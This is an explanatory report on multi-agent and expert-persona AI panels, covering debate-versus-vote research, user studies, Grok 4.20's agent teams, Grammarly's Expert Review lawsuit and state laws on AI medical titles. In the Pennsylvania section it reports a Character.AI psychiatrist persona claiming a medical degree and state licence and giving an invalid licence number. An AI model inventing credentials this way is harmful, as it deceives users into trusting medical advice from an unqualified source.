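In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the same theorem to argue for one agent that thinks for longer. When agents pass messages, each works from a summary of the previous agent's reasoning, which can lose information but can't add any. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, a single agent matched or beat every multi-agent design with the same limit on thinking tokens, except at the smallest limit, which was too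 low for useful reasoning. They add that several agents may do better when the input is so long or cluttered that one agent loses track of it.

#### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns a perfect reasoner, which a language model is not. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. In the strict sense, the coded message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can act on it until someone decodes it. Decoding adds no evidence, but it creates what the paper calls usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a similar idea, that an observer with limited computing power can gain information through computation alone.

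Discussion could help a model in the same way. The lawyer agent's remark about early dismissal contains nothing the model didn't already have, but the planner agent may never have produced it, and may be able to use it once it is in the input. The proof is also compatible with a role that draws out stored knowledge, but it rules out the idea that three personas with one source of evidence are equivalent to three witnesses.

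Repeated answers and longer reasoning can also use extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the proof does not show whether debate or voting makes better use of the same number of tokens. Only experiments can show this, and a later section covers his audit of published studies and his own test.

### *Debate or Vote*

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) goes further, arguing that discussion does not raise the participants' expected accuracy. It models each agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

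Suppose three agents each start with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. On average, 2.1 of their three answers will be right. The expected share of right balls after the round is therefore (7 + 2.1)/(10 + 3) = 70%, the same as at the start. In a particular debate, three right answers would raise the share to 77% and three wrong ones would cut it to 54%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value.

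The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. A lawyer agent and a coach agent may not meet it, because their roles can give them different starting beliefs. Choi and colleagues show that the panel's pooled belief is still a martingale if all agents read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly. The most doubtful assumption is that an agent adds one ball per answer, regardless of how good the reasons for it are.

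Discussion can make the final vote worse even if it leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged, because it can remove the independence that makes voting useful. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote taken before any discussion is right 78% of the time. If they instead copy one another at random until they agree, their unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time.

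#### The experiments

Choi and colleagues compared a single answer, a vote among five agents and a debate among five agents on seven sets of questions. In the main experiment, the agents were copies of one small open model and had no personas. The vote used the agents' answers from before any discussion, so it needed five runs of the model per question, while a debate that added two rounds to those answers needed fifteen.

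| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Debate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Average | 67.0% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

The debate scored 4.5 percentage points higher than a single answer, but the vote scored about three points higher than the debate and used much less compute. Someone who compared the debate only with a single answer might credit the discussion for the gain.

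However, more than half of the vote's average lead over debate comes from Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote got 99 of 100 questions right and debate got 76. On Qwen's five question sets outside arithmetic and school maths, debate was about one point ahead. Across all 14 combinations of model and question set, the vote won seven, tied one and lost six. These results support using voting by default, since it takes less computation, but not the idea that debate is useless on every kind of question.

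The agents' average accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But on formal logic, the accuracy of Qwen's agents fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, while the debaters averaged only 54% after the first exchange. A neutral process would not produce such a drop, so discussion seems to have hurt accuracy there.

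Some earlier gains from debate may have been measurement errors. When Choi and colleagues extracted final answers with an earlier study's method, debate beat voting on school maths by 75% to 67%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94% to 89%. They also tested three GPT-4 agents on four of the question sets, and voting and debate scored within about a point of each other after one or two rounds.

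#### A small test with personas

Another experiment gave the Qwen agents different personas. For school maths, the panel was a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. Voting scored 93.7% and two rounds of debate scored 80.3%. For professional medicine, with personas that included a doctor and a psychologist, debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

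The medical results give some support for using personas in panels that vote. Personas barely changed the average accuracy of a single answer, from 78.7% to 78.9%, but the vote's accuracy rose from 79.4% without personas to 82.4% with them. Perhaps the personas made the agents less likely to make the same errors, which would improve a vote even without discussion. But the gain was only eight correct answers, and there was no such gain in maths, where personas lowered the average accuracy of a single answer from 87.1% to 80.5% and left the vote's accuracy almost unchanged.

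#### Replies to the martingale argument

Several later papers accept the mathematics but dispute the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) counters Choi and colleagues' result with a theory in which one answer that strongly fits the truth raises the expected accuracy of the next round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. It also recommends more varied first answers, which raise the chance that at least one is right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains models for debate, so that their private criticism of what they read tends to point towards the truth.

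Choi and colleagues estimated how much such a bias could help. When they let agents keep any correct answer they found, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This requires knowing the correct answers in advance. A practical version, in which agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer, raised Qwen's overall average to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

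*When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that real debates can depart from the neutral pattern. They help when a minority of agents proposes the right answer and the final step can recover it. An expert role might supply that minority answer. For example, if only the planner agent points out that the savings won't cover a failed move, a simple vote will discard the point. The panel will do better only if the other agents, through discussion, or the moderator can recognise that the planner is right.

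## The view that panels help users see more sides of a question

A user who can read a panel's discussion will see a lone objection even if the panel votes against it, and can decide how much it matters. On this view, a panel may be worth having even if its final answer is no more accurate than a single assistant's, because the user learns something from the discussion.

The São Paulo question suits this argument because nobody can look up the right answer. It depends partly on how the user weighs a better career against the risk of coming home with no money. If the planner and the coach accept the same facts but give opposite advice, the user can see that the choice depends on how much risk they can bear, which a single recommendation could easily hide. The lawyer's point about early dismissal is useful to the user whatever the panel recommends. The user could also ask the planner alone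 how much money would make the move safe, without the coach's enthusiasm influencing the reply.

A panel discussion can teach users a lot even if it adds nothing to the model's own evidence, because users don't know everything the model knows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that talking creates no new evidence is therefore no objection to the view that panels help users see more sides of a question.

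A user can get much of the same benefit from one assistant by asking it for the best case on each side. A panel has to improve on that answer, perhaps because a conversation is easier to follow or because each objection gets a reply. It also has to let the user see the discussion.

### What Grok 4.20 shows its users

Many people may have come across the idea of a panel through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes two modes, single-agent and multi-agent. According to xAI's developer documentation, each agent in the multi-agent mode contributes "its own perspective, reasoning, and findings". The company recommends four agents for focused questions and 16 for "comprehensive, multi-perspective analysis".

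The developer service normally returns only the leader's answer, so users learn of a disagreement only if that answer includes it. Users can ask follow-up questions, but these go to the whole team, and the documentation describes no way to question one agent. It does advise users to specify the perspectives they want and ask for structured output, such as a comparison table. A user could therefore ask Grok to list the points on which its agents disagreed. The leader would still choose and word those points, and the user couldn't check the list against the discussion.

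LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* describes the version for paying subscribers, in which four "independent agents" debate a question before answering. Press reports and unofficial guides call them Grok, Harper, Benjamin and Lucas. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Grok 4.20 beta introduces customizable personal AI agent teams* (2026), Grok coordinates, Harper does research, Benjamin handles logic and computation, and Lucas specialises in creative problem-solving. The article adds that users can customise them.

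These details are secondhand. The software vendor Verdent notes in a guide that the names are widely reported but xAI has not defined the agents in official documentation. An unofficial page on the documentation site Mintlify quotes what it presents as Grok's standing instructions, which include all four names. According to that page, the teammates receive the same prompt and tools as the leader. If so, it's unclear where their specialities would come from, unless the leader assigns them different tasks during the discussion.

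Even if the reports are right, research, logic and creativity are ways of dividing work, not professions. Grok 4.20 is also no longer the newest version. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Musk's SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 and was pitching it more for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot.

### A simulated academic panel

*SimuPanel* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a research system designed to imitate the panel discussions at academic conferences, which many students can't afford to attend. The user chooses a topic and watches expert agents discuss it in a 3D room, where their avatars gesture and speak aloud. The user can scroll back through a transcript and take colour-coded notes. At the end, an agent playing a student in the audience asks one question, and the user can then ask the experts their own questions.

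Each expert agent is based on a real scholar. A program collects the scholar's homepage, articles and public talks, stores passages that the agent can look up during the discussion, and writes a summary of the scholar's interests and beliefs. Before speaking, the agent retrieves relevant passages, analyses and evaluates them, and decides whether to ask, answer, agree, criticise or synthesise. The panel members therefore have different documents to draw on.

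A host agent moves the discussion through an opening, a main part, a convergence and a close. It steps in after every three to six exchanges. Each time, it can let the experts continue, move to a new topic or stage, or steer them back to the subject.

He and colleagues tested which parts of this procedure mattered by generating discussions on five topics in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. Another AI model compared the discussions on qualities such as relevance, coherence and depth. The full procedure scored 38.17 points, a version that only looked up passages before speaking scored 20.00, and a version that wrote the whole dialogue in one go scored 6.67. Retrieval and planning thus greatly improved the model's ratings of the discussions. None of the criteria measured whether the real scholars would have agreed with what their agents said.

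#### What ten students could show

Ten graduate students in human-computer interaction then tried the system. Each attended two simulated panels and answered two open questions about the topic before and after each one. Eight offered new insights after both panels, and the other two after one. A student working on emotion-recognition software said the discussion had raised "bias and cross-cultural issues, which I had previously overlooked".

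The students gave the system 88 out of 100 for usability, but rated their own learning at only 3.40 out of 5. All ten thought the 3D room made the session more engaging and appreciated the host's summaries, although four found its introductions too long. Seven singled out the audience agent, whose questions prompted the experts to propose concrete research methods. Only four students put their own questions to the experts, so the ability to examine one viewpoint at a time may matter less in practice than in theory.

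Participants complained about long sentences, repetitive dialogue and a lack of detail on research methods. Students who didn't know the topic often found the discussion abstract and overwhelming. He and colleagues conclude that the format suits people who already know the basics and want new questions, and is less useful to people who need a concrete solution. The person choosing whether to move to Brazil is probably in the second group.

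Their study had no comparison condition. Most students would have something new to say after spending a session on a topic, whether they had watched a panel, read an article or asked a chatbot for a summary. The results show that students could use the system and came away with ideas, but they are no evidence that a panel teaches more than those alternatives.

### Where people look when views conflict

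Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test in *Argumentative Experience*, asking whether a persona panel reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They compared the panel with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that displays snippets from articles for and against a proposal side by side.

The panel ran on GPT-4. For each topic, it generated personas with professions and short backgrounds. Its instructions deliberately left out which side each persona should take. Users could edit, replace or delete personas before a round-table debate, in which each persona gave one argument of up to 200 words per round. The 40 participants, aged 18 to 34, explored eight questions, four with each system, including whether TikTok should be banned in schools and whether animals should be used for testing. An eye tracker recorded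 which text they looked at. One recording was unusable, which left 39 participants.

The main measure was the share of reading time participants spent on arguments against their own view, where 50% means an equal split. It averaged 52.4% with the panel and 54.5% with the search engine, a difference that was not statistically significant. The panel therefore did not draw more attention to opposing views than the search engine did.

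Participants' beliefs changed little with either system. Shi and colleagues multiplied each change on a five-point opinion scale by the participant's confidence, also on a five-point scale, so someone who moved one step away from their original position with medium confidence would score 3. The average was 0.40 with the panel and 0.47 with the search engine, and the median was zero for both.

#### Choosing who gets to speak

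One reason for the disappointing result is that participants could choose their panel. On average, they picked 0.91 more personas who agreed with them than personas who disagreed. Some participants deliberately did the opposite, and one kept generating personas until an opponent appeared.

The attention measure partly hides this preference, because it divides reading time by the number of personas on each side. Someone who picks three allies and two opponents, and reads all five equally, spends 40% of their time on opposing arguments, but the adjusted measure would record 50%. Shi and colleagues also excluded sessions where a participant looked at only one side, which happened when someone had chosen a panel without opponents. Both decisions make sense for studying how people read when shown both sides, but they make the customisable panel look better for a person's range of views than it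 was.

Participants who chose a larger share of opponents tended to change their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38. Meeting more opposition may have persuaded them, or open-minded people may be more willing both to choose opponents and to change their minds. The correlation therefore doesn't show that forcing a balance of personas on users would have the same effect.

#### The buffering effect

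Shi and colleagues did find one possible advantage. They used a questionnaire to group participants by whether their tendency towards confirmation bias was low, medium or high. Participants with a stronger tendency paid less attention to opposing views with the search engine, but this relationship almost disappeared with the panel. The researchers call this a buffering effect.

The table shows predicted shares of reading time, calculated from their statistical model. The calculation assumes that they coded the three levels as 1, 2 and 3, which fits the averages they report.

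| Tendency towards confirmation bias | Attention to opposing views, search engine | Attention to opposing views, panel |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Medium | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| High | 51.0% | 52.3% |

With the panel, the share of attention given to opposing views is flat across levels of bias, mostly because the least biased participants gave those views less attention than with the search engine. The most biased participants gave them only about one percentage point more. The evidence for any buffering is also weak. The *p*-values are 0.085 for reading time and 0.150 for the number of times participants' eyes settled on the text, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05.

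Shi and colleagues suggest that reading time may understate participants' interest in the panel. The search engine returned dense academic text, while the personas wrote in short bullet points, so participants may have needed less time to understand an opposing persona than an opposing article. This is plausible, and the study could have checked it by testing what participants remembered or understood. But it would not explain why the panel changed participants' beliefs no more than the search engine did.

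### Judging claims with one adviser or two

Shi and colleagues chose controversial questions with no agreed answer, so they could not test whether either system led people to better conclusions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was about whether homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

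Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. They first judged whether a claim was true and stated their confidence. In the debate condition, two GPT-4o advisers then argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources, and the participant could question either. In the other condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, chosen at random. The advisers were assigned positions but not professions, so the study tested organised disagreement rather than expert personas.

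Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues also divided the results by how confident people were in their first judgement. Each cell below shows the figure for two advisers, then the figure for one.

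| Confidence in the first judgement | Final accuracy | Right judgements that became wrong | Wrong judgements that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 76.7% / 56.4% | 11.8% / 40.7% | 61.5% / 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 66.7% / 56.3% | 20.2% / 35.6% | 50.0% / 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 70.7% / 63.4% | 13.1% / 26.7% | 33.3% / 41.9% |

People made better final judgements with two advisers than with one at every level of confidence, especially when they were unsure. This was mainly because fewer people abandoned a right judgement. The differences in how often people corrected a wrong judgement were not statistically significant, and the most confident participants did so more often with a single adviser. Hearing the other side seems to have protected people from a persuasive but mistaken adviser more than it helped them notice their own mistakes.

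Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better after a debate and clearly worse after hearing one adviser. In both conditions, they were most overconfident when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

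#### How good a single adviser would have to be

The single adviser in this experiment was much less reliable than an assistant that tries to answer correctly, because it argued for the false side about half the time. It was persuasive either way. Combining the published figures shows that people were right about 84% of the time after it argued for the truth and about 37% of the time after it argued for a falsehood.

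Those numbers allow a rough estimate of when one adviser would match a debate. If the adviser takes the right side with probability *q*, and people respond as they did in the experiment, the two are equal when

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*) = 0.70

which gives a *q* of about 70%. With an assistant that is right more often than that, people might do better on average by hearing it alone. They would also be badly misled whenever it was wrong. A debate might still be the safer choice for someone who can't tell how reliable the assistant is on the subject at hand, which describes most people who ask for expert advice. This is only an estimate, because people may trust an ordinary assistant more or less than an adviser that openly argues one side.

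When two advisers argue opposite sides of a true-or-false question, one of them must be arguing for the truth. Persona panels lack this advantage because a lawyer, a planner and a coach can all favour the same wrong answer, and then the user never hears the case against it.

### What users liked and what helped them decide

Participants in the eye-tracking study liked the persona panel for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. One said it offered "a more personal, human touch". Another noticed that a persona representing the cosmetics industry took conflicting positions on animal testing, and enjoyed the realism, saying "sometimes they contradict themselves. I really liked that." Such inconsistency may well help a panel show how people argue, but it is a poor quality in an adviser.

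They trusted the search engine more because it linked to articles, but found it tiring to read. The personas were easier to follow, but they repeated themselves in later rounds, offered few concrete solutions, and cited no retrieved sources. Shi and colleagues had built a search component to support the personas' arguments, but dropped it because it slowed the replies and interfered with the eye tracking.

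One participant changed their mind about animal testing after a persona argued that new technology could produce comparable data without animals. They hadn't considered this before, so the panel had shown them a new side of the question, as its defenders hope. Any improvement in their judgement depends on the claim being accurate, and the persona gave them no way to check it. The number of agents may also sway a user, regardless of what the agents argue, and a later section examines this possibility.

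Most earlier user studies of such panels share this weakness. According to Shi and colleagues, these studies relied mainly on ratings and comments, and one study of multi-agent discussions on social media reported more openness to other views without testing an alternative. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Chiang and colleagues, in which a language model playing devil's advocate helped people rely more appropriately on AI advice when making decisions. As in the COVID-19 debates, an agent was assigned to oppose a view, so the opposition did not depend on giving it a profession.

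Designers who want users to hear another side therefore have better evidence for assigning an agent to argue it than for adding another profession. Shi and colleagues suggest labelling each persona's stance, so that users notice when they have chosen a panel that agrees with them. For the São Paulo job, one agent could make the best case for accepting and another the best case for refusing, whatever the program calls them.

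This would be a bad way to handle the visa rules. Shi and colleagues warn that debating a settled fact can lend credibility to a false claim. Even in Rahman and colleagues' successful debates, 12% to 20% of the people who started with the right judgement ended with the wrong one. A panel would do better to look up the rules, give the user the source and debate only whether the move is worth the risk.

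## The view that expert framing gives AI authority it has not earned

Participants in Shi and colleagues' eye-tracking study found the personas easier to follow than a search engine, but had no way to check the personas' claims. Critics of expert framing think professional titles make that problem worse. A user who sees "employment lawyer" above a paragraph about a contract has a reason to trust it, even though no lawyer has looked at the contract and the label only repeats part of an instruction to a language model.

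Critics object that a professional title implies training and accountability the model lacks, that several voices from one model look like independent confirmation, and that a real person's name lends the system a reputation that person did not offer. They worry that even when the advice is good, users will check it less than they should, especially on subjects they know little about.

### What a professional title implies

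Most patients can't judge whether a cardiologist's advice is sound. They rely on the title, which shows that the doctor went to medical school, passed exams and holds a licence that a medical board can take away. The title is useful because other people have checked these qualifications, and it would stop being useful if anyone could adopt it. California began restricting false claims to medical titles in 1980 to stop people from exploiting patients' trust, according to *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and medical titles.

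The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the same bill, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), contrasts licensed professionals, who have years of training, with AI systems that lack "the nuanced clinical judgment needed to properly assess symptoms". That contrast looks weaker since the 2026 tests of MAI-DxO, in which GPT-5 alone did far better on difficult cases than physicians with reference works. But GPT-5 got that result without a specialist title. A patient would learn nothing about the reliability of its answers from seeing "cardiologist" above them, and a developer could put the same word above a much weaker model's answers.

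Being accurate doesn't make an AI expert accountable either. If a human lawyer misreads the dismissal clause in the São Paulo contract, the client can complain to a professional body, which can end the lawyer's career, but the lawyer agent has no career to lose. A court might hold the company behind the agent responsible, but the user would first have to work out which company it was and what it had promised.

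The Senate committee was most concerned about people with limited access to healthcare or little knowledge of medicine or technology, who may be more likely to trust advice that sounds authoritative. These people may also have the most to gain from free medical information, so the committee's concern is a better argument for changing the label than for withdrawing the service.

### Several voices from one model

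People ask for a second medical opinion because two doctors can make different mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely, and a user trusts each expert to be right 80% of the time. If three independent experts agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%

If the three "experts" are personas on one model and always make the same errors, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one answer, and the probability that they are right is still 80%. A user who took them to be independent would think the risk of error was 1.5% when it was 20%.

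Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes, and critics argue that different job titles hide the overlap. A real economist, ethnobotanist and biologist would normally have studied different subjects and read different journals, so their agreement would be some evidence that an answer was right. In Kaesberg and colleagues' example, all three personas agreed on a wrong answer. Three replies labelled "Attempt 1", "Attempt 2" and "Attempt 3" would contain the same information without suggesting that they came from experts with different training.

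This criticism is weaker when the panel's members use different models or documents, as in Microsoft's Council. Its strength also depends on how users react to several personas, which a later section covers.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

The best-known dispute over AI products that use real experts' reputations concerns Expert Review, a feature of the writing assistant Grammarly. Each comment appeared under one expert's name, and the simulated experts didn't answer one another, so the feature was not a panel discussion. But the case shows what can happen when a company attaches real names to a model's advice.

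Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist whose name Grammarly used, describes the feature in her legal complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). Grammarly launched the feature in August 2025 for paying customers, at $12 a month for individuals. When a customer submitted a text, the program displayed the words "finding experts to review your piece", then a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" with a short description of her career.

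Brief comments, each with an expert's name, then appeared beside particular passages. Those attributed to Angwin included "Lead with personal stake" and "Simplify technical tracker description". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert. The customer could then press a button to insert an example.

Grammarly's experts, none of whom appears to have given permission, included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the former US Federal Trade Commissioner Julie Brill. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that the list also included little-known academics and people who had died.

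#### "Inspired by"

Grammarly's defence of the feature rested on labels such as "ideas from" and "inspired by". As the philosopher John Kaag summarised it for Times Higher Education, the company's position was that the suggestions drew on the experts' work and didn't imply that the experts had taken part. The labels support that if read literally, but a name beside a comment on a particular sentence normally means that the person has read the sentence. Kaag called the company's position "garbage" and described the use of scholars' names as a "design choice to make the AI feedback feel more credible".

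It is doubtful that the advice even resembled the experts' own. The journalist Casey Newton tried the feature for Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, and found that the suggestions under the journalist Kara Swisher's name were nothing like the blunt advice he often gets from her. One was to add a digression "of dubious value". Angwin similarly says in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) that the edits under her name "were making the sentences worse, more complex".

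Both journalists had good reason to be annoyed, and neither ran a systematic test. But a few bad comments are enough to hurt someone's reputation. In her complaint, Angwin gives the example of a user who follows advice given under her name, gets a bad grade and blames her.

#### The withdrawal and the lawsuit

Newton's article appeared on 9 March 2026. Two days later, Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, announced that it was disabling Expert Review, and Angwin filed her complaint in federal court in New York. Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that the announcement had come before the lawsuit and that few people had used the feature. He apologised and said it had "missed the mark on what both experts and users expect out of us". He also called the legal claims "without merit" and promised a redesigned version that would do more for both.

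Later that month, Mehrotra gave an interview to Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, whose name had also appeared in the feature. In *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, Patel gave him credit for not cancelling the interview.

Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. Her main claims concern the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Under California's common law, she has to show that Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that she suffered an injury.

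Deception is not on that list, so even if every user had understood that Angwin took no part, she could still argue that Superhuman used her name to sell subscriptions. New York's statute similarly requires written consent before a company uses a living person's name "for the purposes of trade". The statute does not protect the dead experts, although other laws might.

A free speech defence is also possible. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) covers a dispute between the musician Jason Isbell and Suno, which makes AI music software. Suno argues that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech. Superhuman could make a similar argument about "inspired by", but its position would be harder to defend because Grammarly also put names beside individual comments.

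Judge John G. Koeltl is presiding over the Angwin case, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a ruling or settlement.

Persona panels can raise the same problem. SimuPanel models its agents on real scholars, and Kaesberg and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example included Gustave Eiffel as a persona. A research prototype is very different from a subscription service, and few people would think Eiffel had joined a chat. A commercial panel of living economists would be much closer to Expert Review.

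Kaag's own chatbot suggests how to do expert framing properly. He spent 30 hours recording commentary and answers about Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for Rebind, a company that pays its experts under contract and quotes them verbatim. This takes far more work than writing a persona instruction, but the expert has agreed to take part and has said what appears under their name.

### California's AB 489

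When an AI system uses a professional title instead of a person's name, different laws apply. California's Assembly Bill 489, or AB 489, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The state already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain medical titles, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law explicitly covered only people and corporations that misrepresented themselves. The new act closes that gap in two ways, set out in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025):

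- It lets the authorities enforce the existing title bans against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the forbidden terms in its advertising or functionality.
- It forbids any term in an AI system which implies that a licensed human being is providing its care, advice, reports or assessments.

The act applies to companies that build such systems and to those that offer them to the public, so a clinic that buys a chatbot from a software firm could be liable along with the firm. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a conversation in which three medical personas each speak three times under a forbidden title could result in nine violations.

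Each profession's licensing board, such as the Medical Board of California for doctors, enforces the act. A board can ask a court for an injunction and use its other existing powers. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* mentions cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline, and warns that investigators may examine chatbots and websites. The act gives misled patients no new right to sue.

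AB 489 passed the California Assembly by 79 votes to 0, and the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no opponents. Its sponsors were the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and the California branch of the union SEIU. Members of both have a professional interest in keeping AI out of their jobs, but the attorney general and privacy groups also supported the bill.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

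The most direct test in court so far concerns a single persona on Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, the Pennsylvania Department of State accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence.

A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had had about 45,500 interactions with this character. The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired, and the chatbot brought up depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

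It then claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a British registration. When asked directly about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid medical licence number.

Pennsylvania wants an injunction. Besides citing the false number, its lawyers argue that claiming authority to practise medicine "through the use of the title psychiatrist" is itself illegal, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. The law firm Cooley (2026) also reads the statute to mean that a company can break the law merely by using a title that presents it as authorised to practise, even if it never treats anyone.

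According to the law firm Dechert, Character.AI replies that its characters are fictional and meant for roleplay, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. No ruling appears to be public yet. Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's administration called the suit the first of its kind by a US governor. It has also set up a form, a hotline and an email address for reporting similar bots.

A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America shares Pennsylvania's concern. It sent the attorneys general of all 50 states a complaint accusing Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of enabling "therapists" with invented licence numbers and false promises of confidentiality. Kentucky also sued Character.AI, in January 2026, but over harm to children rather than professional credentials.

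### A "cardiologist" that says it is AI

Emilie's invented licence number makes Pennsylvania's case easier to argue than a case against a typical persona panel would be. A health app might instead show a discussion among a "cardiologist", a "neurologist" and a "pharmacist", with a clear notice that all three are AI. None of them would claim a degree or a licence.

The notice should help a panel comply with AB 489's ban on implying that a licensed human is giving the advice. But the act has no express exception for systems that identify themselves as AI, so a board would probably look at the whole display. If the cardiologist persona had a lifelike face and talked about "my patients", a notice at the top of the screen might not be enough.

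The title bans are harder to predict. The official summary of AB 489 says they cover certain words and "any other terms that imply" permission to practise. "Cardiologist" could easily qualify, since it means a kind of doctor. The developer could answer that everyone knows software can't hold a medical licence, so "AI cardiologist" doesn't imply one. The California Board of Psychology takes the stricter view that an AI system using protected titles or descriptors is engaged in unlicensed practice, whether or not it poses as a human being. But that is one board's advice about its own profession, and a court could disagree.

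In Delaware, the notice that the cardiologist is AI could even count against the developer, because it would confirm that a new state law applies. According to Cooley, the law forbids any "nonhuman entity" from using titles that belong to licensed health professions, including "doctor" and similar terms.

New York may go further. Its bill S7263A would make chatbot operators liable for impersonating certain licensed professionals, even if they told users that they were talking to a machine. Dechert reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day and says that the state Senate passed the bill in May 2026. The report of its passage seems to be a mistake. The bill tracker LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists it as sent to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, and the New York State Senate's official page, *S7263* (2025), also places it there.

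| Rule | Status | Would a clear AI notice protect the "cardiologist" label? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 489's ban on implying a licensed human | In force | Probably, unless the rest of the display contradicts it |
| AB 489's extension of the title bans | In force | Uncertain |
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | In force, with the Character.AI case apparently undecided | Uncertain, because the title alone may be enough |
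| Delaware's ban on titles for nonhuman entities | Enacted | Probably not |
| New York's S7263A | A bill in committee as of June 2026 | No |

Many expert personas fall outside these rules. AB 489 covers only health professions, so it doesn't apply to the lawyer, planner and coach on the São Paulo panel, and economists don't need a licence. Hidden roles are probably allowed too. An instruction such as "You are a cardiologist" might count as part of a system's "functionality", but it can hardly mislead a patient who never sees it.

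Even without the title, a medical panel could still be regulated. Cooley notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and that the agency judges intent by how the product works as well as how the company describes it. State rules could also change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, although the order itself did not cancel any.

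### Would clear labels make expert roles harmless?

Character.AI's defence is one form of a broader reply, that people understand roles. People don't seek medical advice from an actor who plays a surgeon, and students in a mock trial know that the judge is a classmate. On this view, a persona title is just a convenient heading, and "financial planner" is shorter than "the part of this answer about pay, savings and moving costs". If the program clearly states that every panel member is AI, users get the benefit of the heading without being deceived. Dechert describes a legal version of this argument, in which someone who knows that a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

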